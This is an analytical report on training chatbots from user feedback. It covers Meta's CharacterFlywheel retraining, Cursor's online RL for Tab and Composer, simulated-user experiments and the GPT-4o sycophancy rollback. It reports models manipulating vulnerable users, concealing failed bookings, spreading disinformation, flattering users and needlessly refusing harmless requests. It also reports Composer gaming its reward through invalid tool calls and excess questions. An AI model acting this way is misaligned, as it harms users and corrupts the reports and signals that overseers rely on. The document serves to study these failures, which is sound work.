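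Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped rising and then studied the highest-rated version, assuming a developer would choose the same one. Stopping somewhat earlier would not have prevented the harm, which began within a few rounds. But each round needed feedback on the latest model. At the pace of OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates in a year, a few rounds would take many months, giving users, journalists and staff time to notice a model encouraging theft or drug use, though they might miss subtler steering. A company could also train for thousands of steps on one batch of ratings, but the reward model would then have to predict how users would react to increasingly permissive answers that few of them had seen.

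The experiment also had no separate reward for safety or helpfulness. The safety data did not substitute for one, because they never penalized the harmful answers that gameable users rewarded. A safety reward model that scored those same answers would directly counter the users' ratings. The closest test of this was the filter that turned rejected conversations into negative examples, which helped in some environments but could not penalize harm the judge missed. Competing rewards are therefore likely to work better against open encouragement of drug use than against a gentle suggestion to skip a film festival.

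The same limit applies to release gates. GPT-4o-mini could identify most of the harmful therapy-talk conversations, so a company that sampled conversations from vulnerable users and had a model review them would probably catch this behaviour before release. To find those users, it would need access to its own traffic and some idea of who is at risk. Some developers now test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests first released with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether it changed what participants believed and did. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They are much closer to the relevant harm than the three older benchmarks, but a model that manipulates only people with a particular profile could still pass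 if few participants fit that profile.

Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. When they tried optimizing over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so their experiment does not support this expectation. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things involved some of the few companies known to train on user feedback, such as Chai. They say only that this training could have caused the behaviour. Those companies also offered companion chatbots, which may attract vulnerable people and lead to intense conversations however they are trained.

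### Competition for simulated audiences

A later experiment studied models that write for an audience instead of advising one person. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and optimized the models for success. Undesirable behaviour increased in all three settings:

| Setting | Gain in success | Increase in undesirable behaviour |
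|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviours |

This happened even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. As in booking-assistance, written instructions did not prevent deception that the audience rewarded.

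The social media result is striking because a small gain in engagement came with almost three times as much disinformation. How serious that is depends on the starting rate, since the same increase would raise 1% to 2.9% or 20% to 58%. Most of the other increases are modest, and more populist rhetoric is not necessarily harmful. None of them resembles the change in therapy-talk, where behaviour that had been nearly absent became the model's normal response to gameable users. The comparison suggests that approval from a broad audience can make a model less honest, but the most extreme advice in these experiments appeared when users specifically rewarded it.

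## Meta's social chatbots: fifteen versions of batch retraining

Williams and colleagues could get new ratings from their simulated users after every round of training. With real users, a company has to release a model, wait for people to talk to it, and train the next one on their feedback. Meta did this fifteen times with the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* is Meta's account of the process, a form of batch retraining in which feedback on one version is used to train the next, in this case about a month later. It is the best public evidence on how such changes add up over many releases.

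Meta finished seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and March 2025. Its stated goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average total engagement of users who engaged at all, apparently counted in messages sent. Depth alone can mislead because it can rise when light users leave. If ten users send 20 messages each and ten others send 2 each, depth is 11. If the ten light users leave, depth rises to 20, although total messages fall from 220 to 200.

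### One cycle

Meta starts with conversations from the version in use. It filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and balances the sample, for example by limiting each character to 3% of the conversations.

Annotators then rank alternative responses by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses. Some judge logged conversations, while others chat with a character themselves. Meta filters the resulting preference pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score responses on those features.

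Meta uses the rankings to train two reward models, both built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One scores single responses and provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The other compares two responses directly, and Meta uses it as an additional check when evaluating a new version. Separate, mostly smaller models predict what a user will do next, such as giving a thumbs-up or replying within ten minutes.

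Each new chatbot starts from Llama 3.1, not from the previous chatbot. Meta first trains it to imitate good responses, many of which come from rejection sampling. This is best-of-n sampling on real users' prompts, except that Meta discards the winning response if its score is too low. A short round of direct preference optimization then fixes urgent problems with safety and style.

Reinforcement learning follows. Meta eventually settled on a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The objective includes a KL penalty.

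Candidates that pass automatic tests and a safety review go into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. Meta then deploys the new version and starts collecting conversations with it.

Most of the reward therefore comes from paid annotators. Users have a less direct influence. Their conversations supply the prompts, their predicted reactions help select training examples, and their engagement helps decide which models and methods Meta keeps. For instance, Meta switched to GRPO after an A/B test showed that GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% over the earlier method. The annotators were also judging engagement, so their ratings and the A/B tests generally led to similar changes.

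### How much engagement rose

The table shows the A/B results for the eight versions after launch. The win rates show how often the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the previous version's, on prompts from users and from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
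| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's team reports that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but the figures show only six did, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Both gains were statistically significant in four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14).

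If every effect lasted and each test used the previous version as its baseline, the eight results would compound to a 21% increase in breadth and a 74% increase in depth. Those are generous assumptions. The results of a one-week test may partly reflect users' response to novelty, and Meta's team says that model updates explain only part of the growth in engagement over the period.

New features also contributed to the gains. Version 9 could make images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and accounts for all of that version's gain. Version 10 could send images without being asked, which Meta's team considers the main reason for its gain. The team names no comparable feature for versions 11 and 13, so training is a more plausible cause of their large increases in depth.

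The characters' style also changed. Meta's team reports that the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The recorded values rise from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a recorded value. Just over half of that rise came before the launch, when Meta relied mainly on annotators and internal testers, so public reactions can't explain that part. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% of responses in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, again mostly before launch. An increase in positive responses from about half to a little under two-thirds doesn't meet the novelty test for extreme behaviour.

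### Version 12

Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user prompts, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. Breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta's team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model into responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. This resembles the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues produced in simulation, but the evidence here comes from real users. Meta's KL penalty did not prevent it, though the team doesn't report the penalty's strength or how far the model moved.

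The fall in depth is less certain than the failure to improve. Its 95% interval nearly reaches zero (−5.6% to −0.2%), and with sixteen results (breadth and depth for eight versions), chance alone would produce an average of 0.4 significant declines if no version had any effect. Still, the version with the highest reward model score on user prompts was the only one that gained no more than a negligible 0.05% on either measure.

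Meta's team responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 followed it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts. A strict 65% limit would have blocked version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11, which had done well at 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 much better, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. The team also treats a large gap as a warning sign. Neither threshold is well established, because there has been only one failure.

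The team also describes a surge in emojis in versions 11 and 12, which they say they corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. The recorded figures don't show this surge. Emojis appeared in 27.8% of version 1's responses, 20.2% of version 10's and 16.7% of version 12's, and there are no figures for later versions. The number of emojis per response may have surged instead, but the 238.5% change that the team attributes to emojis exactly matches the rise in lists, from 3.9% of responses in version 2 to 13.2% in version 15.

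### Why Meta did not train directly on user reactions

In a small study, predicted thumbs-ups and predicted replies agreed closely with the reward model based on annotators. Meta's team nevertheless judged such predictions unfit to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore prefers a long answer to a question that might have led to a better one.
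- **Ending bias.** Thumbs-ups, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes.
- **Uneven rates across uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the response.
- **Earlier turns.** The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest response.

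Delayed feedback and ending bias would train the chatbot to behave badly. The effect of the other two is less obvious. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a score that depends only on the topic or the user's mood is the same for every response and cancels out. The chatbot learns nothing from it, unless it can raise the score by changing the subject to one that gets more positive reactions.

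Meta therefore used predicted thumbs-ups and replies only as additional scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling. This limits how the chatbot can exploit those scores, since it imitates responses written by an existing model. Meta tried other signals, including heart reactions, thumbs-downs and written feedback, but did not keep them.

### What survives a restart

Each version starts from Llama 3.1, but earlier drift can carry over through the training data. Meta keeps its old preference data for training reward models, and in every cycle it rebuilds its fine-tuning data from recent conversations and the best responses from its current pool of models. A new version therefore soon learns to write much like the latest chatbots. Restarting was reliable in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, but there it returned to a fixed model that had learned nothing from previous rounds.

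Stylistic patterns also pass from one version to the next through the prompts. A language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and an earlier chatbot wrote half of those turns in Meta's logs. Meta's team tested this effect by removing every emoji from the text the reward model scored, so that emojis could not be rewarded. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. The team now cleans the prompts as well as the training examples, and reports 60% fewer repetitive phrases, such as "OMG" and "mind blown", in live conversations.

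The KL penalty does little to reduce this inheritance because it applies during reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning has already moved the model away from Llama. The reference model is also a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves overall.

Even keeping the reference model fixed within each cycle would not limit the total change across cycles. Suppose a trait appears in 1% of responses, and each cycle doubles its odds and passes the result to the next cycle through the data. Measured only by whether the trait appears, no single cycle moves the model by more than 0.06 nats, but after eight cycles the model is about 2.7 nats from where it began and the trait appears in 72% of responses.

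Meta's pre-launch tests show small gains accumulating in this way. Annotators preferred each of versions 3 to 7 to the one before in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. If quality lies on a single scale, these odds multiply, and annotators should prefer version 7 to version 2 about 56% of the time. In separate comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, version 2 won 38.5% of the time and version 7 won 46.2%, which implies that version 7 would beat version 2 at a similar rate, about 58%.

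The reward model's errors also seem to accumulate. It gave the same five versions win rates of 56.2% to 57.6%, which compound to about 80%. The comparison is rough because Meta retrained the reward model along the way, but it suggests that a modest overestimate in each cycle can become a large one. Meta's later limit on win rates has the same weakness as a KL penalty, since eight versions that each met the ideal target of 60% could together produce a 96% win rate over the starting version.

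### The cost of old data

The eight public versions came out 31 days apart on average. In that time, a reward model can lose most of its ability to predict annotators' choices. The table shows how often reward models picked the preferred response in a new batch of data, before and after Meta added that batch to their training, compared with 50% for guessing.

| New batch | Logged conversations, before | After | Annotators' own chats, before | After |
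|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

In October, the old reward model was 7 points better than guessing on logged conversations, and the new one was 22 points better. On annotators' own chats, the old model was no better than guessing. Disagreement among annotators lowers all of these figures. When Meta had three people judge each pair, reward models reached about 71% to 73% accuracy where all three agreed, but only about 60% on the labels of one randomly chosen annotator. But disagreement can't explain the decline from one batch to the next, because accuracy recovered once Meta added the new data.

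Meta's team attributes the decline to differences between batches. New versions produce new kinds of responses, so users and annotators write different things to them. The team also changed its annotation questions as the product gained features, although it tried to keep the guidelines consistent. Some of the decline may therefore reflect changes in the product or the annotation rather than in what people like.

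An old reward model can still change a chatbot a great deal, because reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to earn higher scores from it whether or not those scores still predict engagement. But less of that change makes people more engaged. The delay in batch retraining therefore weakens the pressure toward engagement, and fresh data restores it.

Training on recent prompts also helps. Meta's team trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from older versions. In an A/B test, the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The depth gain is larger than those of five of the eight public versions. A company that retrains within hours, as Cursor does with its coding models, should lose much less from outdated prompts.

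The choice of prompts also determines which kinds of conversation training affects most. Meta's team chose prompts whose responses varied most in score. Choosing prompts whose responses had the lowest average scores had first seemed natural, but the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations, so that method over-represented role-play and romance by a factor of four.

### Whether the process corrects itself

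Meta's team describes the process as self-correcting because undesirable traits that appear in one version usually fade within a few more. Some of the figures support this. On internal prompts, the rate at which the chatbot refused harmless requests rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. On user prompts, the rate fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15.

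Staff found these problems and corrected them. In version 13, the chatbot's responses matched the language of Spanish-speaking users only 58% of the time, yet that version had the largest gain in depth of any. Two versions later, the match rate was 98%. The team had also found that its reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts, and collected new comparisons to fix it. Average engagement can rise sharply while a chatbot serves a minority of users badly, so staff have to check for such failures separately.

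Other changes did not reverse. Lists remained more than three times as common as in version 2. The score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. The score on HumanEval, another programming test, was the same for both versions, so the drop may come from a change in how the chatbot formats code. Programming matters little for a social chatbot, but the decline shows that a side effect can grow over several releases even when training restarts from the same weights each time.

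A more basic problem is that Meta's corrections favour engagement. Staff have a reason to remove a trait that reduces engagement or appears on Meta's list of unwanted behaviours, but a trait that keeps people talking and harms them in a way Meta doesn't measure will look like progress. The published results for each version cover refusals, preachiness, sentiment, formatting and obedience to instructions. Meta describes extensive safety checks, but the results include neither a rate of unsafe responses nor a measure of emotional dependence.

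*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, shows what such a measure could look like. It checks for cliffhangers, topics left open to bring the user back, and guilt-inducing remarks about the user's absence. All of these could increase depth. In a working paper described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that many companion apps answered goodbyes with emotional manipulation. Users stayed longer and wrote more, and in some cases their engagement after the goodbye increased up to 14-fold. Training on engagement creates an incentive to prolong conversations, which may do more harm than ending them too soon, as Meta's assistant did after training on hearts.

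Warmth isn't always an improvement either. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion app Character.ai with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios and classed 35.7% of its responses as harmful. As with the rival app Replika, harm was most common when the chatbot supported and mirrored a user in a high-risk state. The rate was 60.3% for users who expressed an intention to do something risky. Many such responses would probably score well on Meta's measures of positive sentiment, cooperation and freedom from preaching.

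Outside criticism has focused more on companion products in general than on Meta's method. Fortune (2023) reported that parents were already objecting to Meta's chatbots based on celebrities, and that 42 states had sued the company over products they said were designed to be addictive for children. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that training for the wrong objective may be one cause of traits that reduce users' autonomy and weaken their human relationships.

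*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), however, cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness as much as contact with another person did, mainly because users felt heard. It also points out that a personal assistant can become more useful the longer someone uses it, so prolonged use isn't bad in itself. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a large study of people's experiences with AI companions, found both real companionship and patterns consistent with behavioural addiction, including damage to offline relationships.

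None of this research measured what happened to users of Meta's characters as the versions changed, and Meta's results don't show whether any version passed the harm test. Meta's A/B tests had already assigned users to different versions at random, so a survey of both groups some months later could have shown whether the people who got the more engaging version were less lonely or saw less of their friends.

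## Cursor's coding models: retraining within hours

Meta needed about a month to turn feedback on one version of its characters into the next. Cursor has done this in hours with two coding models, Tab and Composer. Tab suggests the next small edit as a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes a request in plain language, reads and changes files, and runs commands. Among publicly documented products, these two come closest to online learning, in which a model keeps learning from the people who are using it.

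### How Tab learns to stay silent

Tab makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, it displays the prediction, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025.

Wrong suggestions interrupt people, and sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. A developer could add a separate filter for this. GitHub's Copilot appears to have used one in 2022, a small model with 11 inputs that blocked any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself, using a reward that Jain gives in simplified form:

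- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so showing the suggestion is better only when p is above 25%. More generally, a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one sets the threshold at t. Cursor chooses t, so the same accepted and rejected suggestions could train a model to make suggestions often or rarely.

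To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ ln π(a|s) · R(s, a)],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab does, R is the reward and θ stands for the model's weights. Training makes each sampled action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the reward.

Suppose Tab shows a suggestion 80% of the time in a certain situation, and users accept 10% of the suggestions they see. In 100 such situations, users accept 8 suggestions and reject 72. With a reward of 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection, the total is 6 − 18 = −12, so training makes the suggestion less likely. Tab then stays silent more often, even though silence has a reward of zero. If users accepted 40% instead, the total would be 24 − 12 = +12, and training would make the suggestion more likely.

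If q is the probability of showing the suggestion, the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of q is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). This is close to zero when q is close to zero. A model that has wrongly learned to withhold a suggestion therefore gets little feedback showing that users would have accepted it.

The gradient formula requires on-policy data, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. Repeated around the clock, it would produce 12 to 16 versions a day, each handling about 25 to 33 million requests.

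The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model's accept rate was 25%, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions it made. This is a moderate change in the direction Cursor wanted, from one of the densest sources of feedback any company has described.

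### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large training run of this kind, which started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and used a KL penalty. Simulations can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer's behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a further stage that uses real sessions.

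Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through automatic tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

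In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training increased the rate at which edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. If users had complained after 10% of responses before, the new rate would be about 9.7%, or one fewer complaint per 320 responses. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the margins of error or how many updates produced these gains.

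Cursor calls the training objective noisy and says that it needs large batches to make progress. In a hypothetical example, Cursor would need about 70,000 responses from each version to distinguish a complaint rate of 9.7% from one of 10% by two standard errors. If a single update achieved a tenth of that improvement, Cursor would need about 7 million responses from each version to detect it.

Part of the noise comes from differences between tasks. In simulation, a developer can cancel these out by comparing 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. A live user sees only one attempt, and may complain because the task was hard or the request was unclear. Difficulty affects these reactions so much that Cursor measures it by predicting user satisfaction. O'Keefe and Volkov report in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that users reacted positively to 96% of the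 responses that the predictor rated most likely to succeed, and to 71% of those it rated least likely.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2 research lead Federico Cassano called real-time training "pretty inefficient" because each step has to be very large and chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new data. He also pointed out that it can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one, so there would be no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore does most of the training in simulation and uses people's reactions to refine the result.

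Jackson and colleagues add that training on data from older versions would make over-optimization more likely. If users complained that Composer asked too few questions before editing, training on that batch of data would teach it to ask more. Repeated training on the same batch would keep increasing the number of questions even after Composer was asking too many. Training on reactions to the new version would reverse this, but only if the reward accounts for users' annoyance at needless questions.

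### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer calls a tool whenever it reads a file or runs a command. Some calls are invalid, for instance because the model wrote them in the wrong format. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data, so they received neither a reward nor a penalty. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call was therefore better than a real attempt, which would usually receive a negative reward. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt with a 20% chance of success receives −0.6 on average. As a result, training made invalid calls more common on hard tasks.

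Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the problem. Training can produce this behavior without any insight by the model, although they write that Composer "figured out" the trick. Broken calls occur by accident, and they become more likely whenever training makes valid calls less likely, just as making no suggestion does in Tab.

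In the second hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower the reward, while a question carried no such risk. Some of these questions were welcome, since Cursor wants the model to clarify ambiguous requests and not edit too eagerly. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, whereas in Tab the shift toward inaction stops at the 25% threshold. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the rate. Cursor has not published the details of the quirk or the fix.

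Both hacks raised the measured reward while making Composer less useful, so they are evidence of a conflict between the reward and the real goal. Neither comes close to meeting the harm test. The clarifying questions also fail the novelty test, because Composer already asked them.

### Whether real users catch a cheating model

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but is harder for the model to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They assume that the reward "truly captures what users want", but a model can hack the reward only where it doesn't.

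Training on real user requests eliminates shortcuts that exist only because a task is artificial. For Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working software and trained the model to rebuild them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. A programmer who had really lost that code would welcome either solution, because real requests have no hidden answer that the model is supposed to avoid.

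User feedback can correct other hacks only if users notice the problem, dislike it and react in a way that lowers the reward. In the two known cases, the last condition was not met. Composer users could see the broken tool calls and needless questions, but Cursor had discarded the broken calls and its reward did not penalize the questions enough, so Cursor's staff had to correct the training.

The claim is weakest for problems that users can't see. Code may run correctly but still contain a security flaw or hide errors that will matter later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, long before anyone would notice most such flaws. Measuring whether the edit survives for weeks helps only if someone examines it during those weeks. A simulation may do better, since a developer can add hidden tests or a security scan to the reward. Williams and colleagues' booking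 experiment had the same weakness, because users gave higher ratings when the model concealed a failure.

Users' reactions can also be ambiguous. Cursor has used a measure of user satisfaction to evaluate its model launches, and it counts a user moving on to the next feature as a strong positive signal. But users may also move on after giving up on the agent and fixing the code by hand, or after believing its false claim that the work is finished.

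Staff can also watch for strange behaviour in simulated training. During Composer 2's simulated training, they noticed the model putting long passages of reasoning into code comments and sometimes using only the terminal, so they added rewards to discourage such habits. In both simulated and live training, detecting problems depended on people monitoring the right behaviour.

### Dense signals and rare ratings

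Users rarely gave hearts on Meta's chatbot, but every user who sees a Tab suggestion either accepts it or doesn't. If Tab showed a suggestion on 10% of its requests, it would collect 40 million reactions a day and match the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set in less than four minutes. Each reaction is also more informative. A yes-or-no outcome that is positive a quarter of the time carries 0.81 bits of information, about 70 times as much as one that is positive once in a thousand.

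As with other implicit signals, who volunteers a rating matters less. Heavy users still have more influence, though, and Tab learns nothing about suggestions it doesn't show.

Accepting a suggestion in Cursor is a fairly good sign that it was useful, because the programmer knows what they meant to type and can check a few lines in seconds. A person asking a chatbot about a marriage or an illness can't check the answer as easily. The most common implicit signal in those conversations is whether the user continues, and training on it may reward provocation or dependence. Cursor's results therefore support training on plentiful behavioural data when users can judge the output quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same volume of data would do to a companion chatbot.

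Composer falls between these cases. A large change to a codebase is harder to judge than one line, and the user's next message may depend on many earlier actions by the agent. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work alone for hours, since users will judge finished work. Cassano says the update cycle will eventually have to lengthen as well.

### Fast updates and fast correction

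A five-hour cycle allows about 144 updates in 30 days, compared with about one for Meta's characters. Small changes that would take Meta years to accumulate could therefore build up within weeks. An unwanted behaviour that began in 0.1% of responses would appear in 53% after 30 days if every update raised its odds by 5%.

Frequent releases also let Cursor deploy a correction on the same day. But staff must first notice the problem, and faster training doesn't help them notice it sooner. If they take a week to spot a bad trend, a model on a five-hour cycle will have had 33 more updates by then, while one on a monthly cycle will probably have had none. Fast retraining is therefore safer for behaviours that a company tracks continuously, but riskier for the rest.

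The falling edit rate was easy to track because it was a single number, but Cursor's automatic tests might have missed the drop. One test, described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, checks that the model doesn't change code when the user has only asked a question. A model that edits too rarely would do well on it. Comparing each new version with one from several weeks earlier would make gradual drift easier to see. So would a KL penalty measured from a fixed model, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention using one in real-time training.

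### Later work at Cursor and other products

Cursor has published no further results from real-time training of Composer. Its May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention the method and concentrates on simulated tasks, of which Cursor used 25 times as many as for Composer 2. The announcement also describes a way to correct specific mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, which would barely affect a single reward for a session of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint.

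Cursor also uses feedback in a slower loop. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about training at the company, Robinson (2026) explains that Cursor classifies the weaknesses users report through thumbs ratings and comments. Staff use these reports and A/B test results to create new evaluations and harder training tasks. In this loop, users influence which problems Cursor works on, but their clicks are not used as the training reward.

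Since then Cursor has moved toward larger models developed with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Cursor announced that the two companies trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers interact with agents. This used far more user data than a five-hour update, but it was conventional training on a stored dataset. It is not publicly known whether Cursor still retrains any model every few hours.

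Some companies use user signals to train a smaller component instead of the language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained this router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not say how often it updated the router.

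Such a router affects behavior much less than retraining the models themselves, because it can only choose among existing models. It could still learn to send emotional conversations to whichever model flatters people more. Despite the router's continuous training, Fortune (2025) reported in the week of the launch that developers were complaining of worse performance and that many people blamed the router.

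Cursor released its own router in July 2026 to choose among models from several companies. It trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. O'Keefe and Volkov write that they want to add continuous updating, so the router apparently learns in batches for now.

None of the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI is publicly known to use user feedback every few hours to retrain the language model that writes its chatbot's answers. They could do so without announcing it, but the available evidence suggests they retrain less often. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came months apart, and Meta's published work on heart reactions describes separate training runs on a fixed set of reactions. In September 2025, Jain described Cursor's approach as unusual and wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labels and released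 new models every few months.

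## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the limits of release checks

Because major updates to GPT-4o came months apart, OpenAI's staff had time to test each new version and talk to it before release. The April 2025 version went through the usual checks, and some people who tried it had doubts. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad decisions.

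### What changed in training

The update combined several changes that engineers had tested separately. OpenAI lists better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data among them. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. A week after the release, the company's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

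Changes that look harmless alone can add up even if they don't interact. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its responses, and three changes each raise the odds of flattery by half. Any one of them raises the rate to 7.3%, which testers could easily miss, but all three together raise it to 15%. This may explain why OpenAI approved the separate changes, but not why the combined model passed, since OpenAI tested that too.

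A new reward can also weaken an old one without replacing it. In another invented example, the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while a reward based on ratings scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. The reference model gives each reply half the time, the KL penalty is 0.04, and the primary reward keeps a weight of 1. Ideal training then has these results:

| Weight on ratings | Candid reply's lead in total reward | Flattering replies after training |
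|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 27% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 78% |

When user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still earns more reward than the flattering one, but flattery is more than three times as common as it would be without the ratings. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss this increase.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its hallucination and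 deception measures more to track progress than to block launches. A model that praised a sincere user's bad decision could therefore pass most of the tests that could block its release.

The expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

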